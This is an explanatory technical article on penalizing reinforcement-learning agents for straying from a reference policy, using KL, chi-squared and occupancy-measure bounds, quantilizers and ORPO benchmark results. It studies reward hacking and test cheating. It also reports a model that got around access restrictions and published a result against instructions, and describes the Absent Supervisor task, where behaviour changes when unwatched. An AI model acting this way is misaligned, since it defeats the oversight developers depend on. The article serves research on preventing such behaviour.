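# Regularizing toward a safe reference policy when no trusted reference exists

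## What a reference policy is for, and when none can be trusted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state. A reference policy is a second, fixed policy. The further the agent's policy moves from the reference during training, the larger the penalty on the agent's score.

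Designers want a reference policy because they seldom write a reward that covers everything they care about, and an agent that pursues a flawed reward hard enough tends to exploit the flaw. If they already have a policy whose behaviour they accept, keeping the agent near it limits the damage. Often they have no such policy, either because no human or machine has yet done the task well or because nobody has checked how the available policies behave.

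### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

A traffic simulation shows how a flawed reward goes wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control a few autonomous cars on a highway full of simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, so the true reward, which the agent never observes, is based on commute time. The agent trains on a proxy reward, average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the controlled cars from an on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join and no longer had to brake for merging cars. It also raised average commute time, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

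This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed proxies in four environments, and in five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly, with little warning from the earlier trend.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1. If the agent may choose any policy, including randomized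 ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, and the definition alone doesn't set a threshold below which a trained policy counts as a failure.

A reference policy provides a baseline for judging whether another policy is reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than the reference does. In the traffic simulator, their reference drives the autonomous cars according to a standard model of human driving. It earns a true reward of −2.28 thousand, compared with −57.38 thousand for a policy trained only on average speed.

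The proxy looked sensible beforehand because, under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. This correlation fails only in situations that human drivers almost never create, such as a car parked indefinitely on an on-ramp. The anchor is meant to keep the agent close to human driving, where average speed is still a useful proxy.

### The penalized objective

Training with a reference policy maximizes

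J(π, proxy) − λ · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. J(π, proxy) is the return, the proxy reward that π collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. D is a divergence, a number that equals zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. The regularization weight λ sets how much proxy reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the reference. At λ = 0 the cars stop on the ramp, and at a very large λ the agent just copies the reference. An intermediate λ is meant to allow real improvements while avoiding the hacks. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward for one version of the penalty, given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference.

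The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its answers. The reference policy is the model before this stage of training, and the divergence is KL.

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same action. In a single state it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

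which is the logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over what π actually does; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. The difference matters for rare behaviour. Suppose the reference takes some action once in a thousand times and the trained policy takes it half the time. KL comes to about 2.8 nats and χ² to about 249. If the reference takes the action only once in ten thousand times, KL rises to about 3.9 and χ² to about 2,499. Making the action ten times rarer has cost the agent one more nat under KL and has multiplied the χ² penalty by ten. (Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of χ², which still roughly triples.) Both measures become infinite if π ever takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero.

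Either divergence needs two distributions to compare, and there is a choice here as well. One option is to compare action probabilities state by state, as the language-model penalty does. The other is to compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits, with later visits discounted:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

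where γ, a number below one, is the discount factor and the indicator 1{…} equals one whenever the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Once normalized by the same factor 1 − γ, a policy's return is just the average reward over this distribution. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same under every reward on states and actions, including the true reward that nobody has written down.

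Matching actions closely is a weaker condition. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, where the proxy penalizes insulin use. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference looks almost identical to it action by action, but the small shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that answers one prompt, since there are no later states in which small differences could accumulate, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

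### Trust and competence

The penalty in the objective pulls the agent towards whatever π_ref does, whether or not π_ref is a good policy, so the designers need two separate things from π_ref.

A reference policy must be both trusted and competent. It is trusted if people know, on grounds independent of the proxy reward, that it avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. The grounds must be independent because a policy that hacks the proxy also scores highly on it. The reference is competent if it performs the task well enough that a useful policy lies close by. If it performs poorly, a strong penalty holds the agent near that poor performance, and a weak one lets the agent exploit the proxy again, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) explain in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. There may be no workable penalty in between. In *Modification-Considering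 Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) often found no suitable penalty weight λ in their small test worlds.

The human-driving model has both properties. People know from real roads, without consulting average speed in a simulator, that drivers do not park on on-ramps forever. The model also drives decently, with a true reward of −2.28, compared with −0.93 for a policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on that reward.

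A trusted reference can still be weak. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one in a grid world where the agent should water tomatoes, but where visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. They trained their reference policy on the true reward, so it had no incentive to exploit the sprinkler, but the training layout had only a few of the tomatoes, so it never learned to water the rest. The extreme case is a policy that does nothing, such as a software agent that deletes no files because it issues no commands, and so finishes no work. Because a do-nothing reference gives every other action probability zero, any policy that acts incurs an infinite penalty, and the best solution for every λ above zero is also to do nothing.

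Even a policy of doing nothing can be trusted only to avoid certain harms. In the traffic example, the hack is a car standing still on the ramp, and an insulin pump that delivers nothing will injure a patient with Type 1 diabetes.

A competent but untrusted policy is the more tempting one to choose by mistake, because it looks like a good starting point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the same model got around restrictions on outside access and published a result despite instructions to post it only internally. If a developer used that model, unrepaired, as the reference for the next one, the penalty would protect its habit of working around restrictions as strongly as its mathematical skill.

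Some policies have neither property. A policy that picks insulin doses at random endangers the patient and does not control glucose, so staying near it has no value at any λ.

These qualities are matters of degree, especially competence. In a simulator where the policy sets pandemic restrictions, the reference policy used by Laidlaw and colleagues scored −12.26 on the true reward, far better than the −29.57 of a policy trained on the proxy alone but far worse than the −2.65 of one trained on the true reward. That reference is a respectable safeguard against hacking, but it leaves much room for improvement as a pandemic policy.

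### Two kinds of task with no ready reference

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest case of missing competence. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark from 68 problems posed or studied by Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August 2026 (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues these problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Less systematic attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

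A policy can imitate how mathematicians write and argue, but it had no successful attempts at these problems to learn from. If a proof needs a move that mathematicians rarely make, a reference policy built from their papers gives that move a low probability, and the regularization penalty discourages the step that would solve the problem.

Whether a problem has a reference can change over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may train on those proofs, which would make a reference policy for those problems conceivable. The other 51 still had no reference, as in August.

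Trust is less of a worry here, at least for the finished proof. The benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and the checker's makers designed it to withstand submissions that try to cheat, so the proxy reward is very close to the true one. Extending that protection takes a lot of work. The OpenAI model's disproof of the conjecture mentioned above took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A developer who rewards prose proofs instead has to rely on a person's or a model's judgement, which is again a proxy.

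It is also hard to trust a reference policy for long agentic tasks, in which a model works on its own for hours or days with real tools. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a technical restriction. The long-running model often kept trying, and it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. Recordings of agents that stop at a restriction contain no examples of acceptable behavior an hour later. OpenAI also found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. This is the same problem as in the insulin example.

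Records of past behavior can contain as few examples of success as of good conduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation behind a July 2026 security incident, and that some tasks may have no known solution.

In these episodes, agents reached states absent from the demonstrators' records. None of the episodes tested a divergence penalty, so they cannot show that one would have failed. A state-by-state KL penalty and an occupancy penalty treat such states very differently. A neural network used as π_ref still outputs action probabilities there, so the KL penalty remains easy to compute. But those probabilities are extrapolations, and staying close to them is no evidence of safety. An occupancy penalty discourages the agent from entering those states at all, because the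 reference rarely or never does. It would also keep the agent from any good solution in those states.

When no trusted reference policy exists, researchers have proposed imitating a person they trust, building a policy from explicit safety constraints, learning one cautiously from old data, or keeping a weak policy only as a point of comparison. Which of these can replace the missing reference policy, and what does staying close to the replacement guarantee?

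## What staying close to a reference guarantees

In the favourable case, a trusted reference policy exists and training has kept the agent's policy π within a known divergence of it. A designer would want to know how often π can do something the reference almost never does, and whether a gain in proxy reward brings a gain in true reward. Mathematics gives definite limits on both, but the limits differ greatly between KL and χ² divergence.

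### How common a rare event can become

Consider any event that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent deleting a user's files during a task. Let p be its probability when the reference acts and q its probability when π acts. Then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The left-hand side is the binary KL of q from p, the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The inequality holds because KL measures how well an observer could tell the two policies apart by watching them. An observer who learns only whether the files are gone has less information than one who sees everything the agent did, so the binary KL cannot exceed the full KL.

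Suppose the reference deletes files once in a million tasks, so p = 10⁻⁶. With a KL of 1 nat, the policy's deletion rate q can be as high as 9.5%, and with 10 nats it can reach 76%. KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy that deletes files on every task can have a KL of only ln(1/p), here 13.8 nats. Above that, the bound permits any deletion rate. A safer reference helps little, because even if it deletes files once in a billion tasks, 10 nats still allow a q of 52%.

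The corresponding limit for χ² is

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a χ² divergence of 100, q can be at most about 1%. A safer reference does help here, since reducing p to 10⁻⁹ lowers the limit to 0.03%. KL never exceeds ln(1 + χ²), so a policy with a χ² of 100 has a KL of at most 4.6 nats. But if a designer knew only that KL was 4.6 nats, q could be as high as 38% with p = 10⁻⁶.

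For an agent that acts many times, the KL that matters is between whole courses of action. It equals the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over what π does. At 0.001 nats per step, it reaches 10 nats after 10,000 steps, which is enough for the 76% above.

Designers usually set the regularization weight λ and find out afterwards what divergence results. The divergence can be very sensitive to λ. Suppose a task pays a reward of 1 for passing a test, and the reference never passes honestly but passes by cheating once in a million attempts. The policy that maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference multiplies the reference's probability of each outcome by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales. This policy cheats 2.2% of the time at λ = 0.1, with a KL divergence of about 0.2 nats, and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05.

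All of these limits depend on p, so developers need to know it. If they run the reference 1,000 times and see no deletion, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%. If p is 0.3%, a divergence of one nat allows q to reach 27%. To show by testing alone that p is below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a deletion. Trust in the reference therefore usually has to rest on something besides testing, such as an understanding of why it avoids the event.

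### Capping the ratio with a quantilizer

KL and χ² both average over what π does, so a policy can have a very large probability ratio on some rare behaviour while both stay small. One way to cap the ratio everywhere instead is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

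A quantilizer draws actions from the reference policy, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction f. Actions in the top fraction become 1/f times as likely as they were under the reference, and all others become impossible. No action is ever more than 1/f times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) · expected cost under the reference

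Suppose the reference imitates ordinary traders, whose trades do an average of ten dollars of damage a day to other people. A quantilizer with f = 1% then does at most a thousand dollars of damage a day on average, however badly the proxy ranks the trades. It reaches that limit only if all the damage comes from trades the proxy ranks in the top 1%. The designer doesn't need to know what kind of damage the trades do, but the measure of damage must never be negative. Otherwise harms and benefits could cancel to an average of zero under the reference, and 100 times that average would not limit the quantilizer's damage.

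This guarantee is much stronger than the earlier ones. A quantilizer with f = 1% has a KL of 4.6 nats and a χ² of 99, which nearly match the two budgets compared above. For an event with p = 10⁻⁶, those budgets allowed probabilities of 38% and 1%, while the cap on the ratio allows 0.01%. Choosing the best of n samples from the reference has the same property with n in place of 1/f, because an event can occur in the chosen sample only if it occurs in at least one of the n.

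The cap weakens quickly if the agent applies it at every step. An agent that chooses from the better half of the reference's actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the reference. To keep the cap, a quantilizer has to choose among whole plans, and a long plan drawn from the reference is harder to rank and much harder to improve.

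### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Limiting how often π does something rare doesn't limit how much proxy reward it gets from doing it. For example, a chatbot's answers might normally differ by about one point of reward, but once in a trillion answers, the reference produces one that the reward model overrates by a million points. A policy that copies the reference 99.9% of the time and gives the overrated answer otherwise raises its average proxy reward by 1,000 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.02 nats. Its true reward hardly changes, because it almost always behaves as the reference does.

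Whether a policy can gain so much while staying so close to the reference depends on the tail of the error, meaning how fast large errors become rare. If the policy shifts a small probability q onto answers that the reference gives with probability p, its KL divergence from the reference rises by roughly q · ln(1/p) nats, and its score rises by q times the size of the error. With a light tail, errors of size t have a probability of around e^(−t) or less, so the divergence grows at least as fast as the gain. The largest error expected in a trillion answers is then about 28 points, and the same 0.1% shift would raise the score by 0.03 points instead of 1,000. With a heavy tail, the probability of an error of size t falls only like a power of t, so the gain grows much faster than the divergence. The policy can then always gain more for the same divergence by shifting toward larger, rarer errors.

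*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty works for reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on how heavy-tailed the reward's error is. If the error is light-tailed, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty is relaxed. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the reference.

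Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed error, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as a pass/fail score, can't have a heavy tail, but the cheating example above shows that it can still overwhelm a KL penalty. The failure that Kwa and colleagues prove is that the true reward doesn't improve, which is milder than a collapse.

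χ² does notice the overrated answer. For the chatbot above it comes to about a million, and its square root is about 1,000, as large as the gain in proxy reward. That matching of scales is what makes a guarantee about average reward possible.

### Correlated proxies and a bound on true reward

To say anything about average true reward, one needs some assumption that ties it to the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two are correlated under the reference policy. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, and imagine recording both at every state and action that the reference visits. Each then has an average, J(π_ref, R) or J(π_ref, R̃), and a standard deviation, σ_R or σ_R̃. The proxy is r-correlated if

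E[ (R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃))/σ_R̃ · (R − J(π_ref, R))/σ_R ] = r, with r > 0

where the expectation runs over the occupancy measure of the reference. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In places the reference never goes, such as a ramp blocked by parked cars, the two rewards can be as different as one likes.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers any policy π that visits only states and actions that the reference also visits with some probability:

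(J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R))/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃))/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)) ]

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The right side is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, minus a penalty for how far the occupancy measure of π has moved from the reference's.

For the proof, let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, each rescaled to have mean zero and variance one under the reference. Then Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that r times the true reward doesn't account for, has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference's occupancy measure to π's changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times √χ². The average of Z̃ − rZ under π is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and solving for the average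 of Z gives the theorem.

Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and suppose π gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 4, the term subtracted from that gain is 0.6 · √4 = 1.2, and the true reward must rise by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If π needs a χ² of 16 for the same gain, the subtracted term is 2.4 and the bound falls to −0.5. True reward might still rise, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound reaches zero at a χ² of about 11.

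Despite the factor 1/r, a worse proxy lowers the largest gain the bound can guarantee at a given χ², because the proxy gain in standard deviations can never exceed the square root of χ². Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound is therefore at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times that square root. For r = 0.8 this factor is 0.5, so the example with a χ² of 4 already has the largest gain the theorem can guarantee at that χ². For r = 0.3 the factor is only 0.15, and the proxy gain must reach at least 95% of its maximum before the bound rises above zero.

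Multiplying out the right-hand side and dropping constants gives a training objective, proxy reward minus λ times the square root of χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²). The agent could choose the reference policy, and its penalty is zero. A policy that truly maximizes this objective must therefore score at least as high on it as the reference, so its true reward can't be lower than the reference's.

### Why closeness in actions is not enough

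The theorem compares occupancy measures. A penalty on action probabilities is much easier to compute, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove, using a four-state example, that even a large weight on it can't give the same guarantee in general.

The true reward is +1 in states 1 and 3 and −1 in states 2 and 4. The proxy gives the same rewards in states 1 and 2 but swaps the rewards of states 3 and 4. An agent in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there, while an agent in state 3 can stay or move to state 4. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reference policy leaves state 3 with a probability of 1% at each step. The starting probabilities are chosen so that the proxy is r-correlated with the true reward, say with r = 0.5.

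A policy that leaves state 3 with a probability of 2% instead of 1% is nearly identical to the reference when compared one action at a time, with a KL of 0.004 nats in that state. But it leaves after about 50 steps on average instead of 100, and it spends the extra time in state 4. This raises its proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers its true reward by the same amount. The average KL penalty, counting the states where the two policies agree, is 0.0003, so a designer would need a λ of more than 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

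With a discount factor of 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the necessary λ grows to about 2,600. The total damage is about the same as before, but it is spread over ten times as many steps, and each step departs only a tenth as much from the reference. So any λ fixed in advance fails if the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers every divergence in the family that includes KL and χ², and also any increasing function of the penalty, such as a square root. It doesn't rule out a λ that works in a particular environment, only one that works in all of them.

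An occupancy penalty measures the damage directly. In the example with r = 0.5, the reference spends 12.5% of its discounted time in each of states 3 and 4. The new policy spends 8.3% in state 3 and 16.7% in state 4, and these figures barely change as the horizon grows. The penalty in Theorem 5.1 is 0.14, more than the proxy gain of 0.083, so the change lowers the penalized objective.

This problem doesn't arise for chatbots that answer a single prompt, even if training treats each word of the answer as a separate action. The two KL divergences are still equal when the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as is true of text that grows word by word. For them to be equal, the action penalty must be a sum over the steps, not an average. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to start to differ as developers train language models on long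 conversations and tool use.

### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, on a chatbot, and in a tomato-watering grid world. For the chatbot, a 70-million-parameter reward model served as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. They trained every variant with five random seeds and a range of λ values.

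Occupancy measures are too large to compute exactly in such environments. The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the states and actions of π from those of the reference. Its output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, and ORPO lowers the agent's reward wherever that ratio is high.

The table gives the median true reward over the five seeds at the best λ for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

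| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
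| χ² on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The two kinds of penalty differ most in the insulin simulator, as one would expect, because many slightly low doses add up. Penalties on actions prevented the disaster of unpenalized training, but still left the patient slightly worse off than under the reference. The χ² penalty on state-action occupancy scored −47.6, most of the way to the score from training on the true reward.

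In the traffic environment, where the reward hack is a car that stops and stays stopped, penalties on actions worked well, and penalties on occupancy did only slightly better. In the pandemic simulator, penalties on actions achieved essentially no improvement over the reference policy, while the best occupancy penalty closed about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on true reward.

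The evidence for χ² over KL is more mixed than the evidence for occupancy over actions. χ² clearly won in the grid world, but KL on state occupancy had the best median in the pandemic simulator. For the chatbot, the medians were close, but χ² was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference's, the five trained with χ² won between 52% and 54% of the time, while one of those trained with KL won only 12% of the time.

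All of the penalties look better in this table than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each λ by looking at the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. The choice matters a lot. With the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy in traffic, the best λ gave −1.15 and a λ four times smaller gave −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the pandemic simulator, halving the best λ took the result from −11.17 to −27.16. (Whether there is a workable λ at all is a separate question, and an agent can test for it.)

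A designer who doesn't know r can still apply the theorem cautiously by setting λ to σ_R̃, the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference. The theorem's λ is never larger than σ_R̃, which the designer can measure without access to the true reward. In their full results, this choice with the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy would have given −1.85 in traffic and 7.99 in the grid world, both better than the reference, and −12.20 in the pandemic simulator, about the same as the reference.

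In the insulin simulator it would have given −113.3, much worse than the reference's −72.6. Theorem 5.1 rules out such a result for a policy that actually maximizes the penalized objective, so the cause is probably approximation error in either the discriminator or the policy's training. The values that worked best were a fifth of σ_R̃ in three environments and a fiftieth in the pandemic simulator. The theorem would give a fifth only if r were about 0.98.

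### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO still trains on one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat every reward function whose correlation with the proxy under the reference is r as a possible true reward, and look for the policy whose worst case across these functions is best.

The worst case turns out to have an exact formula. Once the rewards have mean zero and variance one under the reference, the true reward is r times the proxy plus an unknown remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The part of π's departure from the reference that earns proxy reward also earns true reward, at the rate r. The rest of the departure is a sideways movement, and in the worst case the remainder punishes all of it. If G is the average of the rescaled proxy under π, so that G is also the proxy gain, the true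 gain is at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) − G²)

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, G = 2 and a χ² of 4, there is no sideways movement, because 2 is the largest gain a policy with that χ² can have. The guaranteed gain in true reward is then 1.6 standard deviations, where Theorem 5.1 gave 1. With a χ² of 16, the guarantee is −0.48 instead of −0.5. So the newer bound is noticeably better when G is close to the maximum that χ² allows, and almost the same when G is far below it.

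As a training objective, it weights the penalty by √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.8 the weight is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for ORPO when the proxy has a standard deviation of one. At r = 0.3 the weights are 3.2 and 0.95. A designer who considers every reward consistent with a weak proxy has to stay much closer to the reference.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five kinds of environment, also with five seeds. It had better worst-case returns than ORPO and was competitive on true reward. Better worst-case returns are expected from a method trained for the worst case, so that result alone is weak evidence. In a broader test on the traffic and pandemic environments, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Their policies had higher average reward and lower variance than ORPO's over most of the range.

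They also found that, in practice, ORPO's policies sometimes visited states and actions that the reference never visits, which an exact χ² penalty would forbid. This happened because the discriminator received too few training updates and so underestimated how unusual those states were. Training the discriminator for longer, with no other change to ORPO, greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst case. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to detect them.

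A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out many far-fetched rewards and lets the designer see which features a policy is exploiting. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy, which is the usual reason proxies fail.

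Liu and colleagues chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. Unlike the selection in the ORPO experiments, this doesn't use the true reward. But the guarantee holds only if the chosen r matches the real correlation, and they know of no principled way to check whether it does.

### What these bounds need from the reference

The correlation r depends on both the proxy and the reference, so changing the reference changes r. To measure it, designers need true rewards for at least a sample of the reference's behaviour, for instance from careful human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 0.8. No such ratings exist for a task that no one yet knows how to judge. The correlation is also undefined when the reference's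 reward never varies, as with a policy that does nothing and receives a constant reward, because the reward's standard deviation is then zero.

The policy also has to stay among the states and actions that the reference visits. Elsewhere the correlation puts no limit on the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad in Liu and colleagues' worst case. If the only way to improve on the reference leads through a state the reference never reaches, neither bound can guarantee the improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound can fail to show a real improvement even when the policy stays among the visited states and actions. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a small environment in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet no policy brings the bound above zero.

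The designer can count on a policy no worse than the reference, so the value of this guarantee depends on how good the reference is. If the reference is nearly optimal, the trained policy will be too. The ORPO experiments used respectable references: a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and a mixture of hand-written and real government pandemic policies. In each case, the reference was actually a network trained to imitate that source, and a policy close to the network isn't necessarily close to the source. These theorems also hold for a reference that deletes users' files in one task out of ten, and a policy that does the same would still meet the guarantee.

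## When good behaviour lies far from the reference

The inequality that limits how often a policy can delete a user's files also limits how often it can succeed at something the reference rarely manages, because it applies to wanted and unwanted events alike. If the reference is trusted but weak, the behaviour designers hope for is also rare under it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent disasters may prevent that behaviour too.

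### The cost of a rare success

Suppose the reference reaches some outcome with probability p. A policy that always reaches it has q = 1, and the inequality becomes

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ ln(1/p)

A policy can achieve this minimum by copying what the reference does in the cases where it reaches the outcome. Each of those courses of action is then 1/p times as likely as it is under the reference, so the average log-ratio is ln(1/p).

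Suppose solving a puzzle takes five decisive moves, each of which the reference makes once in 10,000 times, plus other moves it makes anyway. The reference then solves the puzzle with probability 10⁻²⁰, and a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of at least 5 · ln(10,000), about 46 nats. Because the divergence measures only how unusual a course of action is under the reference, a designer who sets λ low enough to allow this solution also allows the agent to cause, with certainty, any disaster that has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. Deleting files, which has a reference probability of one in a million, requires less than a third of that divergence.

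Tuning λ doesn't help to tell them apart. Because the best policy at a given λ multiplies the reference's probabilities by e^(reward/λ), as in the earlier cheating example, any two outcomes x and y satisfy

π(x)/π(y) = π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) · e^((R̃(x) − R̃(y))/λ)

If x and y earn the same proxy reward, the last factor is one, and their ratio stays what it was under the reference. Suppose the agent can also pass the puzzle's test by cheating, and the reference cheats once in a million attempts. The trained policy will then cheat 10¹⁴ times for every honest solution, whatever λ is. To make honest solutions as common as cheating, the proxy would have to score them higher by λ · ln(10¹⁴), or about 32λ. (The condition in Theorem 5.1 correctly flags this proxy as nearly worthless, since its correlation with honest success under the reference is about one in ten million.)

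The stricter penalties also limit successes more tightly. A policy that always solves the puzzle has a χ² divergence of 10²⁰ from the reference, and a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the reference's plans solves it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁸.

If a better reference made each decisive move half the time, always solving the puzzle would take only 3.5 nats. With that budget, a one-in-a-million disaster could still happen up to 29% of the time, but with 46 nats it could happen every time. A competent reference is therefore safer as well as more useful, because designers can hold the agent closer to it. Many worthwhile improvements also don't require behaviour that is rare under the reference. If the reference solves a problem in one attempt out of four, solving it every time takes 1.4 nats.

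### When no λ separates progress from hacking

The agent trades off divergence from the reference against the proxy reward each behaviour earns. Opryshko and colleagues examined both in four gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, to see whether any λ could make the agent prefer good behaviour to both hacking and standing still.

Opryshko and colleagues describe Box Moving as a task in which the agent should push a box up a corridor by stepping on arrows. A faulty square at the bottom gives five points every time the agent presses it, but collecting those points repeatedly moves the box down. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, but the agent loses observed reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Tomato Watering has a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. In Rocks and Diamonds,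 each step adds a point for diamonds and subtracts one for rocks, but the agent can flip a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to plus ten.

For each world they trained three policies. The frozen policy, which serves as the reference, learned in a safe version of the world, where the hack was impossible, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the proxy reward in the full world, and the oracle learned from the true reward. A λ works if the penalized objective ranks the oracle above the other two.

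Let J_F, J_H and J_O be the proxy returns of the frozen, hacking and oracle policies, and let D_H and D_O be the divergences of the hacking and oracle policies from the frozen one. The frozen policy has a divergence of zero from itself, so the oracle beats it if J_O − λD_O > J_F, which means

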